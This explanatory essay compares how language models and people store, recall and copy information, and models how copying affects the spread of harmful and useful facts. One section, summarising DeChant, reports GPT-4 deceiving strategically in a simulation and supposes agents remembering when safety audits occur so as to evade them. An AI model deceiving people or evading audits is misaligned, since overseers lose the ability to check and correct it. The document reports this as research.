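# How AI Systems' Recall and Copying Differ from Human Memory, and What This Means for the Spread of Harmful and Useful Information

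## What recall and copying mean for people and for AI systems

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models. These programs take in and pass on information quite differently from people. A person reads slowly, forgets much of the detail, and can pass on knowledge only by telling or showing others. A language model draws on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Because the model is a set of files, a computer can also copy it, and thousands of copies can answer different people at the same time.

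Writers on AI took an interest in these differences well before chatbots worked well. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) counted copying among the advantages of a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software on a computer. Sotala noted that a human needs two or three decades before doing productive work, whereas copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond the hardware to run it. The term is theoretical, and using it does not imply that present AI systems are conscious. The practical worry is that if machines remember everything and can be copied freely, dangerous knowledge, private details and falsehoods may spread further than they ever did between people. One would hope that useful knowledge may spread further too.

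### Four abilities inside "perfect memory"

Encoding, recall, exact copying and rewriting are four different abilities, and language models are much better at some of them than at others. People often treat them as one ability when they say that computers have perfect memory.

Encoding means storing a fact, either in a brain or in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to hold what the model has learned. Recall means producing the stored fact when someone needs it. A person with a name on the tip of their tongue has encoded the name but is failing to recall it.

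In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had encoded a fact and whether they could recall it. To test encoding, they gave a model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact, sampled eight answers, and counted the fact as encoded if most of the gradable answers were right. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in other words and in reverse. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in the test, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without room to work through a question before answering. Interference is a common cause of failed recall in both people and models. It occurs when similar items make the right one harder to retrieve, as when two drugs have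 nearly the same name.

A model can sometimes reproduce long passages of its training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it produces the other 50. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and each is roughly three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Models memorise only portions of their training data, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) links memorisation to passages that occur many times in the data, so a model is more likely to memorise a famous speech than an obscure leaflet.

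Exact copying duplicates a file bit for bit, so anyone can check the copy against the original. Computers have done this for decades, and it works as well on a model's weights as on a photograph. Every copy of the weights includes any mistakes in the original.

Rewriting means passing information on by generating new text from it, such as a summary, a translation or an answer to a question. Each rewrite can introduce errors. People pass on nearly everything this way, and so do chatbots, whose replies are normally new text even when the source is in the model's input. Perfect digital copying therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's answer will match its source.

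### Where an AI system keeps a fact

*Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) opens with a doctor who asks an AI assistant about treatments and gets a recommendation for a drug that went out of use three years earlier. To see how this can happen, suppose that in July 2026 a regulator cuts the recommended starting dose of a drug from 10 milligrams to 5. An AI system can hold the dose in its weights, in its context window or in external memory, a division that *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses.

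Textbooks and web pages from before July 2026 all give the dose as 10 milligrams, and each time such a sentence comes up, training adjusts the model's weights to make "10" a slightly more probable continuation. The weights hold probabilities rather than precise records, as Liang and colleagues explain, which is also why a model can produce a plausible wrong dose when it has little information to draw on. After training, the weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specifications page for one of the company's models, gives June 2026 as the end of the training data and September 2027 as the earliest retirement date. A dose that changed in July 2026 could stay wrong in those weights for more than a year.

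Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and each copy includes the old dose. The holder may be a single company or, if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough disk space. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that people typically cannot identify where or how a model stores a particular piece of information. The practical way to find out what a model has stored is therefore to ask it questions and look at the answers.

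Deletion is harder still. Retraining without the unwanted text is often prohibitively expensive, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact removal computationally infeasible for large models. With approximate methods, it is unclear whether a model that no longer gives the dose has lost it or has only stopped producing it under ordinary questioning. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that someone may be able to reconstruct a removed fact from related knowledge. In the invented case, the model might still hold the tablet strength and the number of tablets a day, which together give the dose. Researchers can overwrite single facts, and one method, MEMIT, handles tens of thousands. But Zhang and colleagues report that edits made in batches or in sequence readily cause unintended changes.

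The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory and gives sizes of up to one million tokens. That is about 555,000 words on newer models and 750,000 on older ones, so the three-quarters rule is only a rough guide. If a pharmacist pastes the July notice into a chat, the model can answer "5 milligrams" even though 10 is still the likelier answer from its weights alone. The detail survives well in the context window because the system keeps a separate, lightly compressed record for each token. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that storage therefore grows with every token the system retains.

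The notice stays in the context window only briefly. The application sends the earlier conversation with each new message, but a new conversation starts without the notice unless another store supplies it. According to Anthropic, accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, so not everything in a full window is equally usable. Near the limit, many products use compaction, which replaces the long record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Compaction rewrites the text, so "5 milligrams, or 2.5 for patients with kidney disease" may become "5 milligrams".

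After an AI system summarises the earlier messages in a chat, the user and the company running the service may both still have the full text. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that the full chat history remains after this summarising. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a longer context does not store information across sessions or provide any way to control deletion and access.

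External memory consists of files, notes or databases outside the model that it can search and read. A hospital might keep its dosing guide there. When someone asks about a dose, a search loads the entry into the context window, and the model answers from that text. The entry lasts until someone changes it. If the guide lists a dose as 10 when it should be 5, a single edit corrects the source for every copy of the model that uses it. Later answers will reflect the correction if the search finds the right entry and the model uses it.

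With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model can also request that such files be created, updated or deleted. The application carries out each request on storage that the application's operator controls. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly rates external stores strongest on permissions, deletion logs and tracing where an item came from, and memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion.

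In consumer products, a sentence that someone types into a chat can pass from the context window into external memory, and may eventually influence the weights of a later model, the only one of these places from which nobody can reliably remove it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it, and that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If the relevant setting is on, OpenAI may also use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models.

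### The human kinds of memory

Working memory holds a few items for the task at hand, such as a dose between reading the chart and filling the syringe. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives examples of three longer-lasting kinds. Episodic memory is the memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris. Semantic memory is the memory of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Procedural memory is the memory of how to do something, such as riding a bicycle. A nurse may know the dose as a fact, remember the night a patient reacted badly to it, and draw it up without thinking about the movements.

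Human memories of events form in stages and change after they are first stored. During encoding, the brain compresses sensory input into a representation. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is central to this step. Consolidation then turns the representation into a long-term form, which researchers commonly think involves moving it partly or completely to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Retrieval starts when a cue reactivates the stored pattern. DeChant notes evidence that retrieval also destabilises a memory, which then has to stabilise again.

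Liang and colleagues compare the context window to working memory and the weights to long-term memory. The comparison provides useful vocabulary, but Han and colleagues caution that it is not evidence of equivalence. The differences are large. A context window can hold half a million words, far more than the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once. Reading a computer file also leaves it unchanged, whereas recalling a human memory can alter it. Human memory has no equivalent of exact copying.

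### Information whose spread matters

How much this matters depends on the information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the dangerous kind, defining an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition deliberately excludes false information, which often does harm in more obvious ways.

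Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard depend on memory to different degrees. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Errors can make such data useless, so exact recall or copying matters a lot. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to build a bomb, which can spread even when people retell it imprecisely. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and a hint shortens the search. A system that picks out the right item could therefore add more to this risk than one that only stores a lot of information.

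Bostrom argues that the best response to potentially harmful information is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own. Clumsy suppression also tends to draw attention to whatever it is meant to hide.

Better recall affects private, false, useful, and true but dangerous information differently, so each kind needs to be considered separately. Information about the drug dose can be any of the four, depending on who has it and when.

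An AI system's better recall directly helps a nurse who needs a drug dose, but only if the dose it recalls is current. A widely used system gives the same dose to many people, whether that dose is current or outdated.

The lethal dose of a poison is information that is both true and dangerous. Reference books already contain such figures, so an AI system may add less by storing them than by finding them quickly and explaining how to act on them. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in what people can do with an AI system compared with what they can do without it. If people would have found the same figure in ten minutes without the system, its flawless recall gives them very little uplift.

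The dose that a named patient takes is private, and a single disclosure to an employer can harm the patient even if the information spreads no further. The risk depends on whether the system can recall a rare item at all, who may ask for it, and whether anyone can delete it. Harm can also occur without a malfunction, as in Bostrom's example of a government database that works as designed but serves a bad purpose under a later government.

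After July, "10 milligrams" is no longer the correct recommendation. Models can invent falsehoods, and better recall should make that rarer, but a model that accurately recalls an outdated source will repeat the outdated dose. Exact copying also makes a second opinion less useful, because a second copy of the same model, given the same question, is much less likely to catch the first one's mistake than a second doctor is to catch a colleague's.

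The reproduction number, R, is a measure of reach from the study of epidemics. It is the average number of new recipients to whom one holder passes an item. The item spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If R is 0.8, one holder passes the item to an average of 0.8 new recipients, they pass it to 0.64 more, and the whole chain, including the first holder, averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people. If R is 1.2, the tenth round adds about six new recipients, and the rounds keep growing until too few people remain who have not heard it.

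An AI system might raise R by making an item easier to pass on. It might also leave R unchanged but start many chains at once. If a chatbot tells a million people an item with an R of 0.8, the item eventually reaches about five million people, as long as the chains rarely overlap.

The effect of information depends on what people do with it as well as how many people it reaches. One person with the right help may do a great deal with it, even if five million others hear it and do nothing. We therefore need to find out which of the supposed advantages in memory and copying AI systems really have today, and which of those change how far information travels or what people do with it.

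## Theoretical arguments that digital memory and copying raise the stakes

The main theoretical arguments come from four writers who considered quite different kinds of machines. Sotala and Bostrom wrote about digital minds that did not yet exist. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compared brains with programs like ChatGPT. Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote about agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as moving a robot or using a website. None of the four was mainly trying to explain how facts pass from one person to another, so their arguments bear on that question indirectly.

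### Copying a mind, or part of one

Unlike an experienced pharmacist, a digital mind can be copied. Sotala pointed out that the size of a human population depends on things like food and medicine, while the number of digital minds would depend mostly on the hardware available to run them. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could start about 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked machines. The estimate assumes that the mind needs 10 trillion operations a second, that personal computers become a hundred times as powerful as they were in 2012, and that the mind is no better at breaking into them than the best malware writers of that time.

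Those inputs are guesses, but they show that hardware sets the limit. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also treat hardware as the limit, and add that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. An operator who replaced every copy this way could change what they all know at once, whereas retraining a profession takes years.

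Sotala treated the transfer of skills as a special case of copying, in which one mind copies a part of itself for others. Once one mind had mastered a skill, all the others could have it. In the extreme case, a population might keep nearly all its skills in a few shared modules, and its members might learn very little individually. But Sotala made this conditional on how far skills "can be modularized". A skill is modular if someone can move it from one mind to another without breaking either. That is hard to do with language models, since people usually can't locate even a single fact in the weights. Sotala accepted that most of the advantages on the list shrink if minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify.

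Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes storage capacity in its list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Human working memory holds about four or five chunks of information. For long-term memory, Bostrom cited an estimate of about one billion bits for an adult brain, which is 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap smartphone holds. He thought it unclear whether anyone fills that space in a lifetime, because people take in information so slowly. If they don't fill it, a larger memory would help them little unless they could also take in information faster.

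Two other items on the list relate to that slowness. The first is that software can be copied accurately any number of times, whereas a newborn child remembers nothing of what its parents learned. The second is that digital minds could share memories by swapping data files. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

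Bostrom added a caveat that people who repeat the argument tend to omit. Direct transfer of memories needs a standard format, so it wouldn't work between just any two machine intelligences, including early whole brain emulations, which are simulations of particular human brains. Two people may both know that Paris is the capital of France, but their brains are wired differently. Copying the strength of one connection from one brain to the other would make no more sense than copying the third word on page 90 of one novel into another.

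An older objection, which Sotala attributes to Bach (2010), is that companies, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would give organisations more of the same kind of power. Sotala replied that organisations can add people to work side by side but can't copy them or transfer skills directly, and that they become less efficient as they grow. This reply is only partly convincing when applied to spreading information. A hospital group can email a new dosing protocol to ten thousand nurses in a minute, but it can't make them all read it, remember it and apply it on a night shift.

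### Hinton on knowledge that dies with the brain

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton gives a reason why brains can't share knowledge the way Bostrom described. Different digital computers run the same program identically, so what the program has learned can outlive any one machine. An alternative is to build very low-power analog hardware and let learning exploit each device's quirks. As in brains, the knowledge then works only on that device and is lost when it fails. Passing it on requires a younger device to imitate the older one's outputs, a kind of education Hinton calls "slow and painful".

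Hinton reached this view while looking for a way to run language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He had assumed for fifty years that making computers more like the brain would improve them, but in early 2023 he decided that digital systems had something the brain could never have. In his account, what lets brains save so much energy also makes them impossible to copy.

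The sharing Hinton has in mind happens during training. Developers load the same weights onto many machines, and each copy works through a different part of the data. Each copy calculates how far to raise or lower every weight to predict its own data better, and this set of numbers is called a gradient. The machines then average their gradients, and every copy applies the average. If a weight is 0.500 in two copies, and one copy's data would raise it by 0.004 while the other's would lower it by 0.002, both copies change it to 0.501. The copies stay identical, and each now reflects data that only the other processed.

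*Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown, 2023) reports that Hinton summed this up roughly as "Whenever one learns anything, all the others know it." This slightly overstates what averaging does. If only one copy in a thousand comes across a web page giving a named patient's dose, averaging divides the resulting weight change by a thousand, whereas a sentence that appears in every copy's data pushes the weights in the same direction in all of them. This fits the link between memorisation and repetition in the training data. Sharing by averaging should therefore tend to work better for textbook facts than for secrets, but this tendency is not reliable enough to protect a patient's privacy.

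Hinton sees great benefits in this as well as danger. One benefit is a family doctor who has in effect seen a hundred million patients, including perhaps 500 with much the same strange symptoms as the current one. He describes the danger most clearly in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), where he says that designing something like Covid will soon be relatively easy with AI, and that misuse gets much easier once a developer releases a large model's weights. People can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Releasing the weights therefore spreads a whole system that can answer questions, which is much more than a document.

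### How much faster weights travel than speech

Hinton often expresses the advantage in bits. In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their changes.

CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) summarises a study in which Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured how fast speech conveys information. They used recordings of 15 short texts in 17 languages, read aloud by ten native speakers of each. For each language, they multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. The result was roughly 39 bits a second in every language, because fast languages such as Spanish carry less information per syllable and slower ones such as Vietnamese carry more.

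Now take an imaginary model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, which is eight bits:

- Size of the file: 1 trillion × 8 = 8 trillion bits
- Time over a link carrying 10 billion bits a second: 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- Time at 39 bits a second: about 205 billion seconds, or some 6,500 years

The size of a model's weights file doesn't measure how much the model knows. The transfer times therefore don't show that a machine can pass on in 13 minutes what would take a person longer than writing has existed. An untrained model, whose weights are random, makes a file of the same size and takes the same 13 minutes to send. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of one doubles the transfer time without doubling what the model knows.

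Coupé and colleagues also measured something different from file size, namely how hard it is to guess the next syllable. One bit corresponds to a choice between two possible syllables and five bits to a choice among 32. File size is the space a file takes up, however predictable its contents are.

Besides, a listener already knows a great deal. Saying "the starting dose is now 5 milligrams" takes about three seconds and conveys about 120 bits at the measured rate. A nurse can act on it straight away, without being sent 8 trillion bits, because she already knows what a dose is and which drug her colleague means.

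The time a person would need depends heavily on what one counts. If Bostrom's estimate of one billion bits for a whole brain is anywhere near right, someone could in principle recite all of it in about 300 days of non-stop talking, rather than 6,500 years. The cable could carry a billion bits in a tenth of a second. Whatever one counts, the cable in this example is about 250 million times as fast as speech.

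Transmission speed seldom limits the spread of a fact, though. People can use the same link to download a library in minutes, but they then have to read it. A second machine can run a set of weights as soon as it has loaded them, which gives it an advantage over a person with a hard disk full of unread books. This helps machines share information with each other, but a person who asks the model something still takes in the answer at reading speed.

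### What copies share in 2026

Hinton's mechanism applies to training, but chatbots in everyday use mostly don't work that way. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the ways an AI system can adapt after release by where the change occurs: in the context window, in an external store, or in the system's own parameters, such as its weights. They describe the first two as already widely used, and changes to the weights after release as still under research. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a chatbot with saved memories to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead.

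If a pharmacist tells one copy of a chatbot about a new dose, the copy that serves the next customer doesn't have that information. It could retrieve it if the operator kept a shared store. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that storage can be separate for each user or centralised, and a hospital with a central store could get fairly close to Bostrom's synchronised copies. When a company trains its next model on users' conversations, what the pharmacist told one copy might also reach every copy of the new model many months later, though the training may not pick it up.

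*Are we in a continual learning overhang?* treats it as a paradox that language models have memory far beyond that of humans but can't build up knowledge from experience as any apprentice does.

Information can spread more widely through text than through weights, which follows from Bostrom's caveat about formats. Copies can average their changes only if they have the same structure and, in practice, the same starting weights. Text is already a common format, so one company's model can write a note that another company's model or a nurse can read. Sharing through text is slower, but it may matter more for how far information travels because it also reaches people.

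The division between fixed weights and stored text may not last. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model identified where it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without further training. The edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, and its accuracy only went up over eight consecutive sessions. No copies pooled what they had learned in this experiment, but an edit to the weights is a change to a file, so an operator could send it to every other copy of that model.

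It is unclear whether operators will want deployed models to alter their own weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that saved memories and revised instructions will come first, because they are cheap and easy to inspect and reverse. Before teams routinely let a working model change its weights, they will need good ways to protect privacy, guard against people planting bad data, and undo changes.

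### DeChant on agents that remember too much

Most of what a model holds in its weights was already public. DeChant is concerned with a more private kind of memory, the record an agent builds of what it did and observed while working. A household robot with a good memory could retain everything it observes in the house. One member of the family might use it to spy on another. The company that sold or rented it might want commercially useful details, and a government might demand its memories to look for forbidden political activity. The robot could also reveal something to a person its owner would never have told.

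DeChant describes three more risks, which have less to do with spreading information. One is that memory makes elaborate deception easier, since a deceptive agent has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people about it. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. But a scratchpad also gives a model room to reason, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

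Memory can also make an agent unpredictable. A robot that once saw its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door might go there by itself when someone asks for cookies, having missed that the owner asked permission. An agent that remembers its own past might also notice when safety audits tend to happen and what they contain, and use this to evade them.

Yet DeChant thinks the same records could make agents safer. They would let people find out what an agent did when nobody was watching. A company or government could use them to check that a customer hadn't used a peaceful system for military purposes. They would also help people explain an agent's behaviour, which requires first knowing what the agent did.

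The last benefit on DeChant's list is that an agent's own past is the easiest kind of information to keep from it. An agent with internet access can look up almost anything public, including material that its developers carefully left out of the training data, but its own history isn't on the internet. Controls on an agent's memory could therefore do quite a lot to protect a family's private life, but very little to keep a published poison recipe out of reach.

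DeChant proposes four principles for building such memories:

1. People should be able to interpret the memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can separate from the rest of the system.
4. Agents should not be able to edit them.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change the record and keeping it intact. In practice, a user who can delete any memory can also delete evidence of having misused the agent, so the benefits for monitoring depend on who has permission to delete what. Anthropic's memory tool already departs from the fourth principle by letting a model request changes to its own files.

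According to DeChant, it may sometimes be best for all agents to have the same memories, which would make their behaviour more regular, but some agents may need memories that they never share, so that dangerous information doesn't spread. Bostrom presented hourly synchronisation as something digital minds would be able to do, while DeChant treats it as something their designers can decide against.

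### The premises underneath

None of these writers sets out the full argument about spreading information, but it can be roughly reconstructed from what they have in common. It has four premises: digital systems keep information exactly, these systems are cheap to copy, whoever receives the information can use it, and a lack of information had been holding people back. If all four are true, digital memory and copying should greatly increase what people can do, for good or ill. Each premise can fail in its own way, and testing each one requires different evidence.

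| Premise | How it could fail | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems keep information exactly | A model stores only part of what it reads, or can't recall what it has stored | Memory experiments; measurements of what models store and retrieve; recall tests in long texts |
| Copies are cheap | Hardware is scarce, or the copies don't share what they learn | Observation of systems in use |
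| Recipients can use what they receive | Rewriting damages the information, or the recipient can't make sense of it | Experiments that pass information between AI systems; trials with people |
| Information was the bottleneck | People lacked skill, equipment, money or motive instead | Trials with people; observation of systems in use |

Of these arguments, the claim that digital models are cheap to copy has the best support, as long as it refers to copying files and not to what the copies learn later. The claim that models keep information exactly is much weaker, because it is true of the weights as a file but not of most of the text used to train them. The averaging Hinton describes can produce thousands of identical copies, but each contains a blend of what the separate copies learned.

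For what Bostrom calls idea hazards, exactness hardly matters anyway, and everything depends on the other premises.

All four writers give the least attention to the claim that information was the bottleneck, though this premise matters most for harm. Someone who has a perfect protocol but no laboratory isn't much closer to making a pathogen. Sotala and Bostrom were comparing minds with other minds, so they had little reason to discuss whether a person who learned a fact could use it.

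### When better copying makes something spread

How much accuracy matters for spread depends on where an item starts. The reproduction number, R, can be split into three factors:

R = contacts × acceptance × usable fidelity

Contacts are the people one holder tells. Acceptance is the share of contacts who believe the item and are willing to pass it on. Usable fidelity is the share of those people who end up with a version good enough to act on.

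The numbers in this example are invented. Each person who holds a piece of information tells 10 others, and a fifth of them accept it. If 40 per cent of those who accept it get a usable version, the average number of new holders per existing holder, R, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If better copying raises that share to 90 per cent, R is 1.8. Starting from one holder, the tenth round of retelling adds about 0.1 new holders (0.8¹⁰) in the first case and about 357 (1.8¹⁰) in the second. Slightly more than doubling fidelity therefore makes the tenth round more than three thousand times as large.

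The item in this example could be a recipe for a poison or an instruction to clinics to keep a certain vaccine between 2 and 8 degrees and never freeze it. If people forget the part about freezing, they ruin the vaccine, so a usable version has to include it. The formula doesn't depend on whether the information is good for people. With the same contacts and acceptance, the vaccine instruction dies out at a fidelity of 0.4 and reaches 357 new recipients in the tenth round at 0.9.

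A correction may do worse, because accepting it means giving up an existing belief. Suppose that only a tenth of those who hear "the dose is 5 milligrams, not 10" accept it. At a fidelity of 0.9, R is also 0.9, and the tenth round adds about a third of a person on average. Flawless copying would raise R only to 1. Since fidelity can't exceed 100 per cent, R can't exceed contacts multiplied by acceptance. Perfect memory therefore can't keep an item spreading if too few people believe it or repeat it.

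The three factors also affect each other. Suppose a chatbot rewords the vaccine instruction to suit each listener. Acceptance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but the rewording loses details, so fidelity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. R is then 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the same as before. Experiments that pass text from one AI system to another measure how much fidelity is lost in practice.

This assumes that R stays the same from round to round and that nobody hears the item twice. Real social groups overlap, so 357 is better read as a sign of fast growth than as a forecast.

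### Books, search engines and the people on the other side

An obvious objection to this argument is that exact copying is old. Every copy in a print run of a medical handbook lists the same doses. Digital files made copying almost free decades ago, and search engines made those files easy to find. If perfect copies were enough for people to put dangerous knowledge to use, libraries should already have had that effect.

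A library leaves most of the work to the reader. A nurse whose vaccine fridge failed overnight, for example, might need a leaflet giving the storage temperature, a separate document from the manufacturer on how long the vials can stay above it, and the fridge's temperature log. The nurse may not read the leaflet's language very well. A search engine can find the documents, but a chatbot can combine them with the log and explain, in the nurse's own language, whether to throw the vials away. Search engines already did much of the retrieving, so the bigger change is that chatbots combine information and fit the answer to the person asking. These abilities would be just as useful to someone who had found half the steps of a dangerous procedure and couldn't work out how they fit together.

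This is a good reply, but it weakens the original argument. Combining documents and fitting an answer to someone both involve rewriting, which can introduce errors. If the chatbot just quotes the leaflet, the nurse gets an exact copy but is hardly better off than with a search engine, whereas an answer it works out is more useful but may be wrong. People who are worried or excited about AI sometimes speak as though a single answer were both as exact as a file and as helpful as an expert. A system can show the leaflet next to its answer so that the nurse can check it, but then she has to do some of the reading herself.

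Defenders also gain from these abilities. Facts about a pathogen help people develop vaccines against it, and a description of a software flaw helps engineers fix it. Hinton's doctor with a hundred million patients is also a defender, in a sense.

There is no reason to expect the harms and benefits to cancel out, because they require different numbers of people to act. Hinton worries in the Nobel Prize interview that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". A dangerous instruction only has to reach one person who is willing and able to use it, so R hardly matters. A vaccine instruction has to reach thousands of clinics, and their staff have to follow it. If the attacker could already find the instruction, better copying and higher fidelity could therefore help the vaccine campaign more than they help the attacker. The attacker might gain more from the patient, personal explanation that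 a book can't give.

How much either side gains depends on what was stopping them before. Clear storage instructions won't help a clinic much if it has no working fridge. Instructions may not help an attacker much either if they are short of equipment or practical skill. Trials that compare people working with and without an AI system can show how often this happens.

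## Experiments on human memory and direct comparisons with AI models

Claims that AI systems remember more than people require a measurement of how much people remember. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements in 1879 and 1880, with himself as the only subject. He used nonsense syllables because poems and other meaningful material varied too much. He memorised them in rows of 13 and relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days.

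Ebbinghaus later scored the results by "savings", the share of the original effort that a person saves when relearning the material. If a list takes 25 repetitions on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, the saving is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015). Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. The researchers compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the subjects of an earlier German replication.

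| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

Forgetting starts fast and then slows. Ebbinghaus lost two thirds of the benefit within a day but still had most of the remainder a month later. Dros's figure of 4 per cent is probably too low, because he learned all the lists for the 31-day test early on, when he was learning fastest. Correcting for this raises the figure to about 14 per cent.

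Four people memorising nonsense syllables are too few to support broad conclusions about human memory. Savings also differ from recall, because someone who can't recall a single syllable of an old list may still relearn it faster than a new one. The method therefore detects material that a person has encoded but can't recall.

Over a few seconds, human memory is limited more by how many items it can hold than by how long it can hold them. George Miller put the limit at seven items, plus or minus two, in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four chunks in 2001. The two figures are easier to reconcile if people group items, since someone who hears 1, 9, 4, 5 can store it as one year. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people could repeat 6.88 digits on average.

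### Recognising is easier than recalling

People do far better when they only have to recognise something rather than recall it. In 1973 the psychologist Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures for a few seconds each. Given a choice between an old picture and a new one, they picked the old one 83 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If they recognised some pictures and guessed at the rest, they recognised about 66 per cent (0.66 + 0.34 ÷ 2 = 0.83), or about 6,600 pictures.

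Recalling a picture means producing it with little help, whereas in a recognition test the picture is already on the screen and a vague sense of having seen it is enough. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out that the wrong answers in the early experiments were also rather unlike the right ones. People may therefore have needed only the gist, since someone who remembered "a wedding" could reject a picture of a beach.

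Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours. They then tested them on pairs of pictures, asking which of the two they had seen before. People chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. The participants hadn't known which objects the test would include or which new pictures would appear beside them, so they must have stored a good deal of detail about most of the objects.

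This depends partly on the material. Each of the 2,500 objects was of a different kind, which probably reduced confusion between them. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes another experiment, in which people recognised about 85 per cent of 400 pictures of doors, but accuracy fell by 20 per cent once the researchers removed the details around the doors. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports that Roy Shoval and colleagues found this large capacity only for meaningful images.

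Recognition does little to help people pass information on. A nurse who would pick the right storage temperature from two options on a form may be unable to recall it for a colleague over the phone. Recognition does help someone using a search engine, who only has to spot the right page.

### Where the billion bits came from

The estimate Bostrom cited, that an adult's long-term memory holds a billion bits, comes from sensitive tests like these. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, published it in 1986, and Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) explains how Landauer calculated it.

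Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes to days later, they answered questions, often true/false or multiple choice, so that even a faint memory could produce a correct answer. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to show how well a clever person could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided it by the study time. The result was about two bits a second for every kind of material. Someone who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day over 70 years would accumulate about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. Landauer meant the estimate to be right only to within a factor of ten or so.

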